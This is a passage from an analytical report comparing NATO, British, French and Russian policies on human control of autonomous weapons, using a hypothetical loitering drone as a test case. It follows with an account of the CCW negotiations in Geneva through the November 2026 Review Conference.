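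The public texts provide for no inspection of national weapons, no complaints procedure and no sanction for a breach. If an ally fielded a drone that nobody could switch off, the other allies could object in the board or in private. If the drone killed civilians unlawfully, courts could act, but they would apply the law of armed conflict, which would bind that ally even without the principles.

### Britain: human involvement that fits the context

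The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out British policy, including five ethical principles that overlap heavily with NATO's. Joint Service Publication 936, the 2024 instruction on dependable AI, tells staff how to carry out that policy. It rests on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain thus uses the word "control", which the United States avoids, and lets the form of that control depend on the circumstances. People can be involved at any point in a system's life, but the ministry insists that their involvement must always be enough to achieve meaningful control over the system's operation and effects.

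Britain does not rule out any category of weapon in advance. The ministry has declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could find a way.

For the thirty-minute drone, the project team would have a good deal of work to do:

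- state, for every agreed context of use, where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable;
- define the conditions in which the software is meant to work, and constrain its behaviour, for instance by area, time or function;
- analyse which tasks fall to people and which to software, so that there is no "accountability gap";
- rate the ethical risk, which determines who has to approve the project.

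The ministry pays special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force. Projects rated critical or severe go to the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Those rated moderate can stay within an organisation such as the Army. The rating reflects the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This is normal practice in risk management, but it means that a team that is optimistic about its safeguards may keep the decision at a lower level.

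Unlike NATO, Britain sets consequences for when a system fails. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the armed forces must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The ministry's main organisations must also submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

These are orders within one ministry, though, and the ministry can relax them. The instruction's cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot comply may "tailor" the requirements after assessing the added risk, and senior officers may have to trade ethical risks against military needs. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a British military ethics project, confirms that the public has no access to the second part of the instruction, the risk assessment toolkit, so outsiders can't see in detail how this works.

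Britain's definition of an autonomous system is less strict than it was in 2011. A system now qualifies if it can act on high-level goals and choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight, which probably covers a drone that compares silhouettes with a library of tanks. The Ministry of Defence also reproduces a NATO definition that requires "contextual understanding of the world, itself, and the situation". The drone arguably lacks this understanding, so an official who wanted to keep it out of the debate on autonomy could cite the NATO definition.

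### France: the line between two kinds of weapon

In April 2019 the French armed forces minister promised that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". The following January the ministry asked its Defence Ethics Committee for advice on autonomous lethal weapons. The committee reports directly to the minister, as one of its members explained on the military affairs site War on the Rocks. Its answer, the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), distinguishes two categories:

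- A lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework of use, and can act without any assessment of the situation by military command.
- A partially autonomous lethal weapon system, or PALWS, carries out tasks such as identifying and engaging targets after commanders have assessed the situation and set limits of space and time. It also includes safeguards against failure, misuse and commanders' neglect of their duties.

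The committee rejects the first and accepts the second under conditions. It opposes the use, manufacture and export of LAWS but wants research to continue, partly so that French forces can defend themselves against such weapons. Its reasons include familiar doubts about whether LAWS could comply with humanitarian law, but some are more particular to France. The constitution requires that the country's leaders be free to direct the armed forces, and a weapon that operates outside its assigned framework takes some of that freedom away. This matters for escalation because a government can't limit a clash if its weapons may widen it on their own.

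The distinction is weak because the rejected category may be empty. France said at the Geneva talks that fully autonomous systems did "not yet exist". The committee notes that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a human would have programmed it to do so. Two French parliamentarians, Gouttefarde and Ganay, used a broader definition in 2020, covering weapons that choose and engage a target on their own in a changing environment. The thirty-minute drone is a LAWS under their definition, but under the committee's it is a PALWS, which France may use.

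The committee's position isn't entirely firm either, since it concedes that overriding the framework could in exceptional cases give an operational advantage and be acceptable to commanders. It therefore wants the distinction to rest on technical and organisational safeguards as well as on proper use.

The committee's guidelines for acceptable weapons are nevertheless more concrete than anything in NATO's principles. Only the chain of command may cancel a mission in progress or change its targets. One PALWS may not give another a mission outside the original framework without prior approval, a rule that would matter in a swarm. The committee would also prefer no machine learning during missions, so that engineers can control what the software learns.

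The opinion is advisory and does not by itself bind the armed forces, but EGE's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a report from a French business school, treats it as having consolidated the national position. The committee set decision-support software aside in 2021 and addressed military AI more broadly in its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). In June 2026 the government classed defence AI as an essential security interest, which allows it to use special procurement procedures under EU law, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am (2026).

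### The thirty-minute drone under all three

| | NATO | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the drone | Acceptable within a tested use case | Acceptable if humans keep meaningful control | Acceptable as a PALWS |
| Area and time limits | No specific rule | Some constraint, which may be area, time or function | Both, for every mission |
| New target or area in mid-flight | No specific rule | Fresh look at human control if the context of use changes | Only on orders from the chain of command |
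| Loss of the radio link | Ability to disengage or deactivate, method left open | No fixed rule, depends on context | Means of keeping control, with self-destruction as one option |
| Serious misbehaviour | Disengagement or deactivation | Withdrawal from service until a review | Investigation of causes and lessons |

The NATO, British and French principles would all allow the drone to strike without a person's approval. They also agree that a human remains responsible and that the drone must be tested first. The French committee says explicitly that humans can exercise control by supervising high-level goals instead of each action.

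Suppose the software were changed so that, when the box is empty, the drone could go on to search the next valley. Under NATO's principles, this would simply be another intended function to test. A British team would have to analyse the change and might have to accept a higher risk rating. The French committee would object, because a PALWS must never be able to leave its framework without a decision by the chain of command. The officer could avoid the problem by drawing a bigger box at the start, but she would then have to consider what is in the second valley before launching.

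It is harder to settle what a drone should do when jamming cuts off contact. The French committee lists self-destruction on loss of contact among several possible safeguards, along with constant communication and a device for aborting the manoeuvre. It makes none of them compulsory, but it does insist that commanders keep assessing the situation and reporting. A drone that is out of contact for 22 minutes cannot help with either duty, unless a report after the mission is enough. In Britain, the team could argue that a small operating area and a short time limit amount to meaningful control in an empty valley but not in a village. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision to whoever approves the argument.

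The French opinion is also the only one of the three to treat escalation as a specific danger of these weapons. It warns that faster action could make it easier for fighting to escalate to extremes. Yet none of its 25 guidelines calls for a commander to consider how the enemy will interpret a strike.

### Are the principles too general?

An obvious criticism of NATO's principles is that they don't settle specific cases. Three of the six use "appropriate" or "appropriately", usually where a rule would need a threshold. Two allied officers could disagree about whether to launch a drone into a valley where signals are jammed, and both could cite the governability principle without misreading it.

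The case for general wording is that an alliance needs a common minimum. Its members differ in law, equipment and willingness to take risks, and some already have reservations about NATO's targeting doctrine. A more detailed text would probably have attracted more reservations or never been published. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that shared processes build trust between allies, so commanders hesitate less before using the AI tools available to them. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the American, British and NATO wordings as "three policy formulations, one legal substrate", which suggests that the differences in phrasing matter less than they seem to.

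The legal point is weaker than it sounds, because governments that accept the same law, such as Austria and the United States, still disagree about whether it requires human control. The practical point is stronger, but it has limits. Before British forces use another country's AI, a senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, a check that would be unnecessary if NATO's minimum standards were sufficient.

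The minimum rules out some weapons, though few armies want them. A drone with no boundary, timer or means of recall would clearly fail the principle of governability, and a weapon for which nobody would answer would fail the principle of responsibility. In the cases that allies are likely to argue about, such as the drone in the jammed valley, the officer has to rely on her own country's rules. NATO could narrow this gap without a treaty if its review board published a few worked cases with the board's answer to each. Other governments would then have a firmer basis for judging the alliance, although Russia objects to the whole idea of "responsible" use.

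## Russia: the 2022 concept and its case against new rules

NATO governments promise to use military AI responsibly, but in a June 2026 position paper, the Russian Federation (2026) objected that standards of "responsible application" are subjective and don't specify who applies them or by what criteria. Russia proposes instead that states keep their weapons under human control, that each state decide for itself how to do so, and that nobody add new restrictions to the law.

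### The 2022 concept

In 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry adopted a concept on how the armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI, and Russia presented it at the Geneva talks in March 2023. In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) calls a document released that month the ministry's only official public text on AI across the armed forces. He writes that it enshrines human control over "many aspects" of military AI, which falls short of all of them. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, describes the concept as internal guidelines on human accountability. Russia cites the concept at the UN, along with training programmes and administrative orders, as evidence that its forces observe humanitarian law.

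Russia's more detailed submissions to the UN place responsibility on the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use. This person must understand how the weapon works, decide whether to use it, and plan its use. States, developers and manufacturers also answer for their own decisions. An officer who sends a drone to search a set area for armoured vehicles would therefore be responsible for the strike, but nobody would have to approve the particular vehicle it attacks. The result is the same under the American directive and NATO's principles.

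Russia gives commanders wide discretion. It lists limits on targets, time and area as ways of exercising control, but does not specify any. Its submissions of 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not name any officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before the army fields it. Russia says it reviews the legality of new weapons under national procedures. The United States does this too, but it has published the questions its senior reviewers must answer.

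### Control by other means

In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". It says a weapon's control system should allow "intervention by a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or to deactivate it partly or completely.

The word "or" matters because Russia doesn't define an upper-level control system. If the term means a headquarters staffed by officers, people keep indirect control. If it means software that coordinates drones, one machine could meet the requirement by switching off another. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* makes a similar complaint, that the American text could allow non-human operators. However, the directive defines an operator as a person, and Russia's submission has no such definition.

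Read literally, the intervention clause is stricter than the American directive in one respect. A drone that searches for targets after losing its radio link can pass the Pentagon's reviews even though nobody can intervene in what it does. But Russia loosens the requirement by adding that states may choose the "specific forms and methods" of control and may use means other than direct control. It lists eight such means, most of which have some counterpart in the American or NATO texts.

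| Russia's list | US Directive 3000.09 | NATO's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and fault tolerance | Design must minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements | Reliability within well-defined use cases |
| Limits on types of target | No general rule | No specific rule |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | Time and area must match the commander's and operator's intentions | No specific rule |
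| Timely intervention and deactivation | Trained operators must know how to switch functions on and off | Ability to disengage or deactivate, method left open |
| Testing in real operating conditions | Realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Testing throughout the system's life |
| Admitting only trained people to operate the system | Trained operators | No specific rule |
| Control over production | Not among the conditions for senior approval | No specific rule |
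| Control over the sorting and disposal of parts | Not among the conditions for senior approval | No specific rule |

The American directive makes its conditions compulsory for the weapons it covers, whereas Russia writes that control "can be exercised" by the means on its list. The difference is clearest in limits on time and area, which the directive requires and Russia lists as one option among eight. Under Russia's approach, a state could choose other options and still claim to exercise control.

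Of the eight measures, only intervention and deactivation give anyone control during the mission. Limits on targets, time and area can be good ones, but they are set beforehand. Reliability, testing and factory inspection make the weapon more likely to do what its designers intended, but they don't let a commander change anything once it is flying. Controlling the disposal of parts may keep components out of the wrong hands, but it doesn't affect a strike. A Russian official could fairly answer that the eight measures are meant to work together, but the submission doesn't specify how many a weapon needs, or which ones.

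The submission's one much stronger safeguard is continuous monitoring by an operator who can terminate the mission in an emergency, which would keep a human on the loop. However, Russia puts this in a separate list of ways to minimise risk, and says only that states "may" take those measures.

Russia rejects the terms that others use for the same problem. In 2024 it rejected "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement". In 2025 it also rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which most governments at the Geneva talks supported. It argues that these categories have no general relation to law and only politicise the discussion. None of these phrases comes from the Geneva Conventions, but neither does Russia's own term "upper-level control system", and Russia's list of controls begins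 with "increased reliability".

Russia used to be less hostile to the term "meaningful human control". Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, summarises the official position as treating the loss of such control over lethal autonomous weapons as inadmissible, although Russia doubted that anyone could define "meaningful" without politicising it. In 2021 Russia committed itself to human control over these weapons however advanced they might become, and already wanted states to choose the methods.

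The June 2026 paper is looser than the 2025 submission. It lists timely intervention and deactivation only among "possible methods" of maintaining control, and does not separately call for a control system that allows them. Russia may only have shortened the text, since it refers readers to the 2025 submission for its principles. If Moscow repeats the shorter version at future talks, the change will look more like a retreat.

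Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon narrows the debate further. In 2024 it proposed "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator. A drone that explodes on its target is arguably ordnance, and an officer who draws its search area is arguably involved. The definition could therefore exclude the weapons most likely to fight without human approval, as does the French category of weapons that can rewrite their own rules. The 2025 submission uses the broader term "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies", so its list of controls isn't limited to a class of weapon that nobody has built.

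### The case against new rules

Russia argues that humanitarian law binds people and states whatever weapon they use, so a commander may not attack civilians with a robot any more than with a rifle. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Governments haven't agreed on what "AI" or an autonomous weapon is, so a ban would have uncertain scope and might cover highly automated systems that are accurate because they are automated. The Lieber Institute places Russia with the United States among the "traditionalists", who think existing obligations and weapon reviews are enough.

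Russia is right that there is no legal vacuum, but that doesn't mean the existing rules give an answer in hard cases. Russia conceded this in 2026 when it wrote that a "unified and clear understanding" of how the law works in practice with military AI is a necessary precondition for states to meet their obligations. If so, the law isn't yet sufficient, because governments don't have that understanding. They could reach it through agreed guidance, without a treaty, but somebody has to propose a standard, and Russia has rejected the main candidates. Article 36 doesn't provide that understanding either because, as Russia itself points out, it doesn't prescribe how to conduct a review or oblige a state to share the result.

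Spoljaric (2023), in *ICRC President calls for new, binding international constraints*, takes the opposite view on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and warns of stark risks if autonomous weapons remain unconstrained. A binding rule could give commanders a threshold that current law leaves open, such as how long a weapon may search without contact. States would also have to agree on definitions they have so far failed to settle. Russia treats this lack of agreement as a reason not to start, but a narrowly drafted rule would be a better response.

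Russia's second argument is that machines can make fewer mistakes than human operators, who can misread a screen when tired or frightened. Russia adds that automation can reduce harm caused by an operator's "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". A July 2022 letter from its ambassador, summarised by Zysk, includes revenge, panic and prejudice among the human weaknesses. By this argument, more accurate guidance would mean fewer unintended strikes on civilians.

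Russia's argument has some merit, since a weapon that reliably distinguished a tank from a bus would be an improvement on a frightened soldier. But Russia presents the advantage as "common knowledge" and supplies no error rates, and software can fail in other ways, such as mistaking one vehicle for another in weather not covered by its training data. It is also odd that Russia lists moral attitudes as a source of error. They lead some soldiers to commit atrocities but lead others to refuse unlawful orders, and a machine without them will do neither.

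The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence against Russia's argument than it first appears. According to the Lieber Institute, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and casualties from them rose by 120 per cent over 2024. The article concludes that Russia's AI-assisted drones have damaged compliance with the law. But some of its clearest examples involve drones on fibre-optic cables, whose operators keep real-time control and can abort an attack. Investigators have documented crews using this control to hunt civilians. Neither better software nor a human in the loop prevents an operator from deliberately striking civilians. These cases are little evidence of whether software misidentifies targets more often than people do, but they undermine the assumption that Russian forces hit civilians mainly because their operators make mistakes.

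Russia's third complaint is about the Western-backed summits on responsible military AI, which it calls "destructive" because a limited group writes standards there and would then present them to everyone else as finished. Its point about limited participation is reasonable. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* records that the US-led Political Declaration grew from 32 endorsing states to 54, which is still under a third of the UN's membership. States that had no part in drafting a text have good reason not to treat it as universal.

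Russia's preferences fit this principle poorly. It regards the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the best forum, although fewer states belong to the Convention than to the UN. In 2026 it opposed a new UN working group open to all members, citing cost and duplication, and it objected to using General Assembly resolutions that some states had voted against. The forums it favours work by consensus, which lets any participant block a decision, even one that nearly all the others want. A large military power has obvious reasons to want that, and so do small states that fear a rule made without them.

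### Adviser or replacement

Russian officials have emphasised different future roles for military AI. In August 2023 Alexander Osadchuk, who headed the Defence Ministry's directorate for innovation, told an interviewer that AI would never have the right to use weapons. He accepted its use for identifying objects and offering tips for decisions, the state news agency TASS reported. Eight months earlier, President Vladimir Putin had called for AI at every level of military decision-making, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022). Recent experience was said to show that weapons operating quickly and almost automatically were the most effective.

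The two statements are compatible as long as a person can keep up. Russian military writers disagree mainly about what happens when a person no longer can.

One camp sees AI as an adviser that collects and sorts information, while the commander decides. Bendett reports an argument from Defence Ministry circles that a neural network will miss the ingenious and risky solutions a human finds under pressure, because it learns from a sample limited by what experts know and the manuals contain, and a commander's lifetime of experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

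This argument makes a stronger case for keeping human generals than for keeping human drone pilots, because planning an operation may require ingenuity but recognising a missile launcher doesn't. It also assumes that networks learn only from human examples, although programs that train by playing against themselves have found strong moves in the board game Go that experts had overlooked. War is much messier than Go, so the point about experience retains some force, but these grounds alone don't show that it is true "in principle".

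The other camp expects a gradual transfer of functions to machines. Russian writers distinguish "automation", which covers remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, from "intellectualization", which adds machine learning and the ability to adapt. Soviet engineers were already good at automation. As intellectualization advances, the human role could shrink to watching the battlefield, analysing robotic systems' decisions and monitoring orders to attack. Humans would then move from being "in the loop" to "on the loop", the same shift forecast for American forces in the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine. The deputy director of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, an agency modelled on the Pentagon's research arm, went further in 2020, remarking that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively.

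Vasily Burenok, a prominent author on military AI, headed the Defence Ministry institute that leads research in the field. He wrote about AI in April 2021 in *Military Thought*, the armed forces' main theoretical journal. According to Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a set of unsigned study notes on a survey of Russian writing, he holds that integrating AI will determine how effective forces are in combat. An army that believed this would find it difficult to limit AI to giving advice, since each function left to a person would look like a handicap, although the view itself doesn't call for removing the commander.

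General V.B. Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff Academy, drew no clear line either. The NATO Defense College quotes him on using AI for everything "from intelligence and weapons management to strategic forecasting and decision-making". In its 2022 collection of translated journal articles, *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, CNA singles out the article *Transforming the Content of War* as reflecting much of current Russian military thinking.

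Puranen and Kukkola (2025), however, caution in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* that the debates in journals don't entirely match how the ministry prepares for war. While theorists wrote about winning through information, the ministry kept planning for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence. Chatham House's *Military applications of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a pragmatic approach in which AI mostly amplifies existing methods of warfare. The official promise of a human decision-maker may therefore be sincere about the present but give little assurance about a weapon that enters service in 2035.

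### The search for one command system

Russia has wanted an automated command system for decades, one that would collect reports from every unit, show all headquarters the same picture, and pass orders down to the weapons. The ground forces began work around 2000 on a unified tactical system, known by its Russian initials as ESU TZ, but it had not become the army's common system by the 2022 invasion. The airborne forces had meanwhile adopted a separate system, Andromeda-D.

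Russia's leaders have continued to ask for better command systems. Putin said in December 2022 that the command and communication system needed to be improved to work "under any conditions". TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* lists communications and control equipment among the priorities of the armaments programme for 2027–2036. Russia faces obstacles besides money. Bendett describes an army that was fighting largely with equipment designed decades ago and had too few AI specialists, and says many civilian programmers emigrated after February 2022.

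Knowt reports 2015 planning figures from a Russian military academy's proposal to automate the logistics of mobile missile units. The aim was to process information 2.8 times faster but make decisions only 1.3 times faster. These were targets for a mathematical model, not field results, but they indicate where pressure on human control would come from. If software speeds up reports much more than decisions, the commander becomes the slowest part of the system, and someone will eventually propose removing him from it.

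The missing network also affects Russia's promise at the UN, because a higher-level system can intervene in what a weapon does only if the two are connected. Where the network is patchy or the enemy jams it, the only remaining control is the limits programmed before launch, and Russia's submission leaves those to national discretion.

### Measured damage

Russian military theorists hold that deterrence can continue after the shooting starts. The idea is to inflict limited, deliberately chosen damage, enough to convince the enemy that it will lose more than it gains by fighting on, while holding more destructive options in reserve.

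A commander might, for example, destroy one of an enemy's three large fuel depots with conventional missiles, leave the other two standing, and wait for a reply. For this to work, the missiles have to hit the right depot and do roughly the intended damage. The enemy must also notice that the attacker held back and have time to think about it. Better sensors and targeting software could make the strike more accurate and help the attacker find out what it destroyed. They would not make the enemy see the strike as restraint, because a government that has just lost one large depot may well conclude that the other two are next.

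Faster decisions could make the method more dangerous, because it depends on the enemy pausing after a strike. If the enemy's software recommends a counterstrike within minutes, commanders may order one before their government has considered whether the first attack was meant to be limited. None of the eight controls in the 2025 submission deals with how an enemy would interpret a strike, and the American and NATO texts don't address this either.

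Russian authors disagree about AI's overall effect. A group of Defence Ministry researchers led by Protasov, whose work Knowt summarises, describe two possible outcomes. AI might produce a "universal" deterrence in which the balance between the powers is completely stable, or it could lead one side to believe wrongly that its superiority is assured, which would raise the risk of unintended escalation. The second seems more plausible during a transition, when neither government has seen the other's systems perform in a major war and each relies mainly on its own tests.

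The wider Russian debate also leans towards pessimism. Zysk cites *Transforming the Content of War* for the view that AI could change how crises escalate and upset the strategic balance. *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), from a Moscow university, considers weapons with AI more dangerous than traditional ones because they are fast and partly unpredictable. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) adds a more specific fear, that AI-enabled conventional drones could attack Russia's nuclear forces or their command posts.

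That fear is a problem for the theory of measured damage, which depends on a recognisable difference between a limited conventional strike and a strategic one. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian arms control expert, argued in 2018 that AI blurs this difference because non-nuclear weapons can take on strategic missions. An attacker might choose a radar site as a small and proportionate target for a few cheap drones. If the radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles, the defender may see the strike as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

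## The Geneva negotiations and China's position

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Russia, the United States and China all want the discussions to stay there, and so do most of the states that want a treaty. In November 2026 the convention's members agreed to develop an international instrument on these weapons over the next two years, but they did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

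### How one state can stop a treaty

The CCW is a framework whose protocols each restrict one type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, and 111 states had joined the laser protocol by May 2026, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 notes in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The parties decide by consensus, so a state that opposes a protocol can prevent its adoption as well as decline to join it. The group of governmental experts that prepares texts on autonomous weapons also works by consensus, so an opponent can block a text there or, if that fails, at the meeting of the parties that receives the group's report.

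Supporters of consensus argue that rules on autonomous weapons achieve little unless the states that build the weapons take part. Japan made this argument to the UN in 2024. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows that consensus can work, since the parties agreed to ban the weapons before any army had used them. But blinding lasers could do little for armies that other weapons could not, so armies lost little by giving them up. Drones that find their own targets are worth much more to the states that would have to accept limits on them.

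### From principles to a draft

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties first put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and held three rounds of informal meetings before the expert group began work in 2017. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 affirm humanitarian law and add that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Almost any government could accept this, whatever its other disagreements.

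In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could become part of a treaty or a voluntary code. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft that delegations revised over thirty days of formal meetings. Officially they adopted the result on 4 September 2026, but they finished early the next morning, after the chair proposed stopping the clock.

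The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can kill and can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude weapons for which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide the specific targets and timing.

Before the adoption, which took place without a vote, the chair, in den Bosch, read two clarifications into the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first was that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people themselves have determined, such as one particular formation. If people only name a category and the weapon picks targets within it, the weapon is autonomous. The American directive makes the same distinction. The second clarification was that a weapon is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended, so it still meets the description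 if its manufacturer calls the autonomous mode secondary.

On the human role, the elements require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law. They list measures that states should take for this purpose:

- keep the weapon under a responsible human chain of command;
- set appropriate limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- make it possible, as far as feasible, to stop or deactivate the weapon;
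- guard against biased data and against automation bias.

The drone that searches a marked area for thirty minutes would meet these conditions fairly easily. Its commander has limited the area, time and type of target, and can abort the mission while the radio link works. Once a jammer cuts the link, the commander could argue that stopping the drone is no longer feasible. The elements are more specific than NATO's principles, but the jammed drone's status under them is roughly the same as under the American directive.

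### The words they fought over

Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description. Most other states wanted to drop it, because keeping it would let a government claim that a weapon built to wound people or wreck equipment lay outside the rules. The word stayed, though the chair recorded that any system with the listed capabilities counts, which reduces the loophole but probably doesn't close it.

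A longer dispute concerned the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most governments supported in 2025 and Russia rejected. India and Israel asked whether it would require control at every stage from design to use. In March 2026 several states pressed for such a requirement, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

In September the chair, the United States and Turkey used the phrase "control and human judgment" instead, with "human" attached only to the second noun. The change in wording may not be significant. France said afterwards that the report reaffirms that humans exercise control, and Italy described the control as direct or indirect. Still, the new word order would suit a government that wanted to count software as control, which Russia's term "upper-level control system" might allow.

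Delegations cut a good deal in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the losses:

- references to design and development;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- all international law other than humanitarian law;
- the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability".

The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

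Russia had already objected to those four words in 2025, so their removal was a success for Moscow. It is an odd outcome for NATO, whose own principles include reliability, explainability and traceability. The removal of "design and development" may matter more in practice, because engineers decide what a drone can recognise long before an officer launches it. A text that starts with the use of the weapon covers those decisions only indirectly.

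Some omissions resulted from a lack of time or agreement rather than a late objection. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the group could not agree on what to prohibit and had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A proposed ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had broad support but was dropped. France regretted that there were no limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. The French ethics committee treats that ability as the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

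Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, do not demand constant direct human control and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. In den Bosch called the text a "monumental result" when he presented it a week later, while Austria found it "quite below our expectations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria's assessment is more accurate on restrictions. The agreed description is still an achievement, because for over a decade governments could avoid discussing limits by saying that nobody knew what an autonomous weapon was.

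### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. The parties could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure and so never formally reviewed how the convention and its protocols were working.

They did agree on what the expert group should do next, after considering very different proposals.

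| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Alternative in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
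| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The seven states wanted to settle the remaining disputes during treaty negotiations instead of discussing them again first. Their goal had wide support. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, gives a figure of around 100. In early September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, six of them outside the convention. Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, either supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

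NATO members were divided. In September 2025, 42 parties to the convention declared themselves ready to negotiate an instrument, without specifying its legal form. Seventeen of NATO's 32 members signed the declaration, including France, Germany and Italy, but the United States, Britain, Poland and the Baltic states did not. A year later, Belgium co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol, France said it could accept negotiations but would settle for less, and Britain asked for a mandate with "broad support". Turkey and the United States opposed a binding text.

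Russia, the United States and Israel opposed the plan for quick treaty talks, but for different reasons. Russia objects to new restrictions in principle. Its delegate repeated that position in September and said he wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks at the conference to obstruct tougher limits.

The United States was willing to draft a document, provided that it wasn't binding. In a paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had demonstrated a need for new legal limits. The points about revision and ratification are fair, but they could be made against most weapons treaties.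 They also don't help a state that wants assurance about its neighbour's drones, because the neighbour could ignore a voluntary document at any time. The American timetable would have produced a first version more than three years after the conference.

Israel's reasons are harder to establish because the final document does not name the objectors or explain their positions. Israel's objections in 2025 were about scope, specifically the word "lethal" and the stages at which humans must exercise control.

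Thöni told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, so the parties compromised on "develop". The group must produce, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how to implement it. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing, and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The final document will have the number CCW/CONF.VII/11.

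Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the parties had missed an opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which asked only for elements, and it gives the group two years instead of three. But the group again has only ten days a year. In 2027 it meets on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, at an estimated cost of $348,700.

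The undecided question will come up again in 2028 under the same consensus rule. Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol, and Austria can block one for a voluntary code. The group is therefore quite likely to produce a report that sets out both options without recommending either.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, either through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, or outside the UN, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa and South Korea both warned in September against splitting the work between forums. The mine treaty stigmatised a weapon that many armies had considered ordinary, but Russia never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would give these countries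 the same reason to stay out or withdraw.

### The votes in New York

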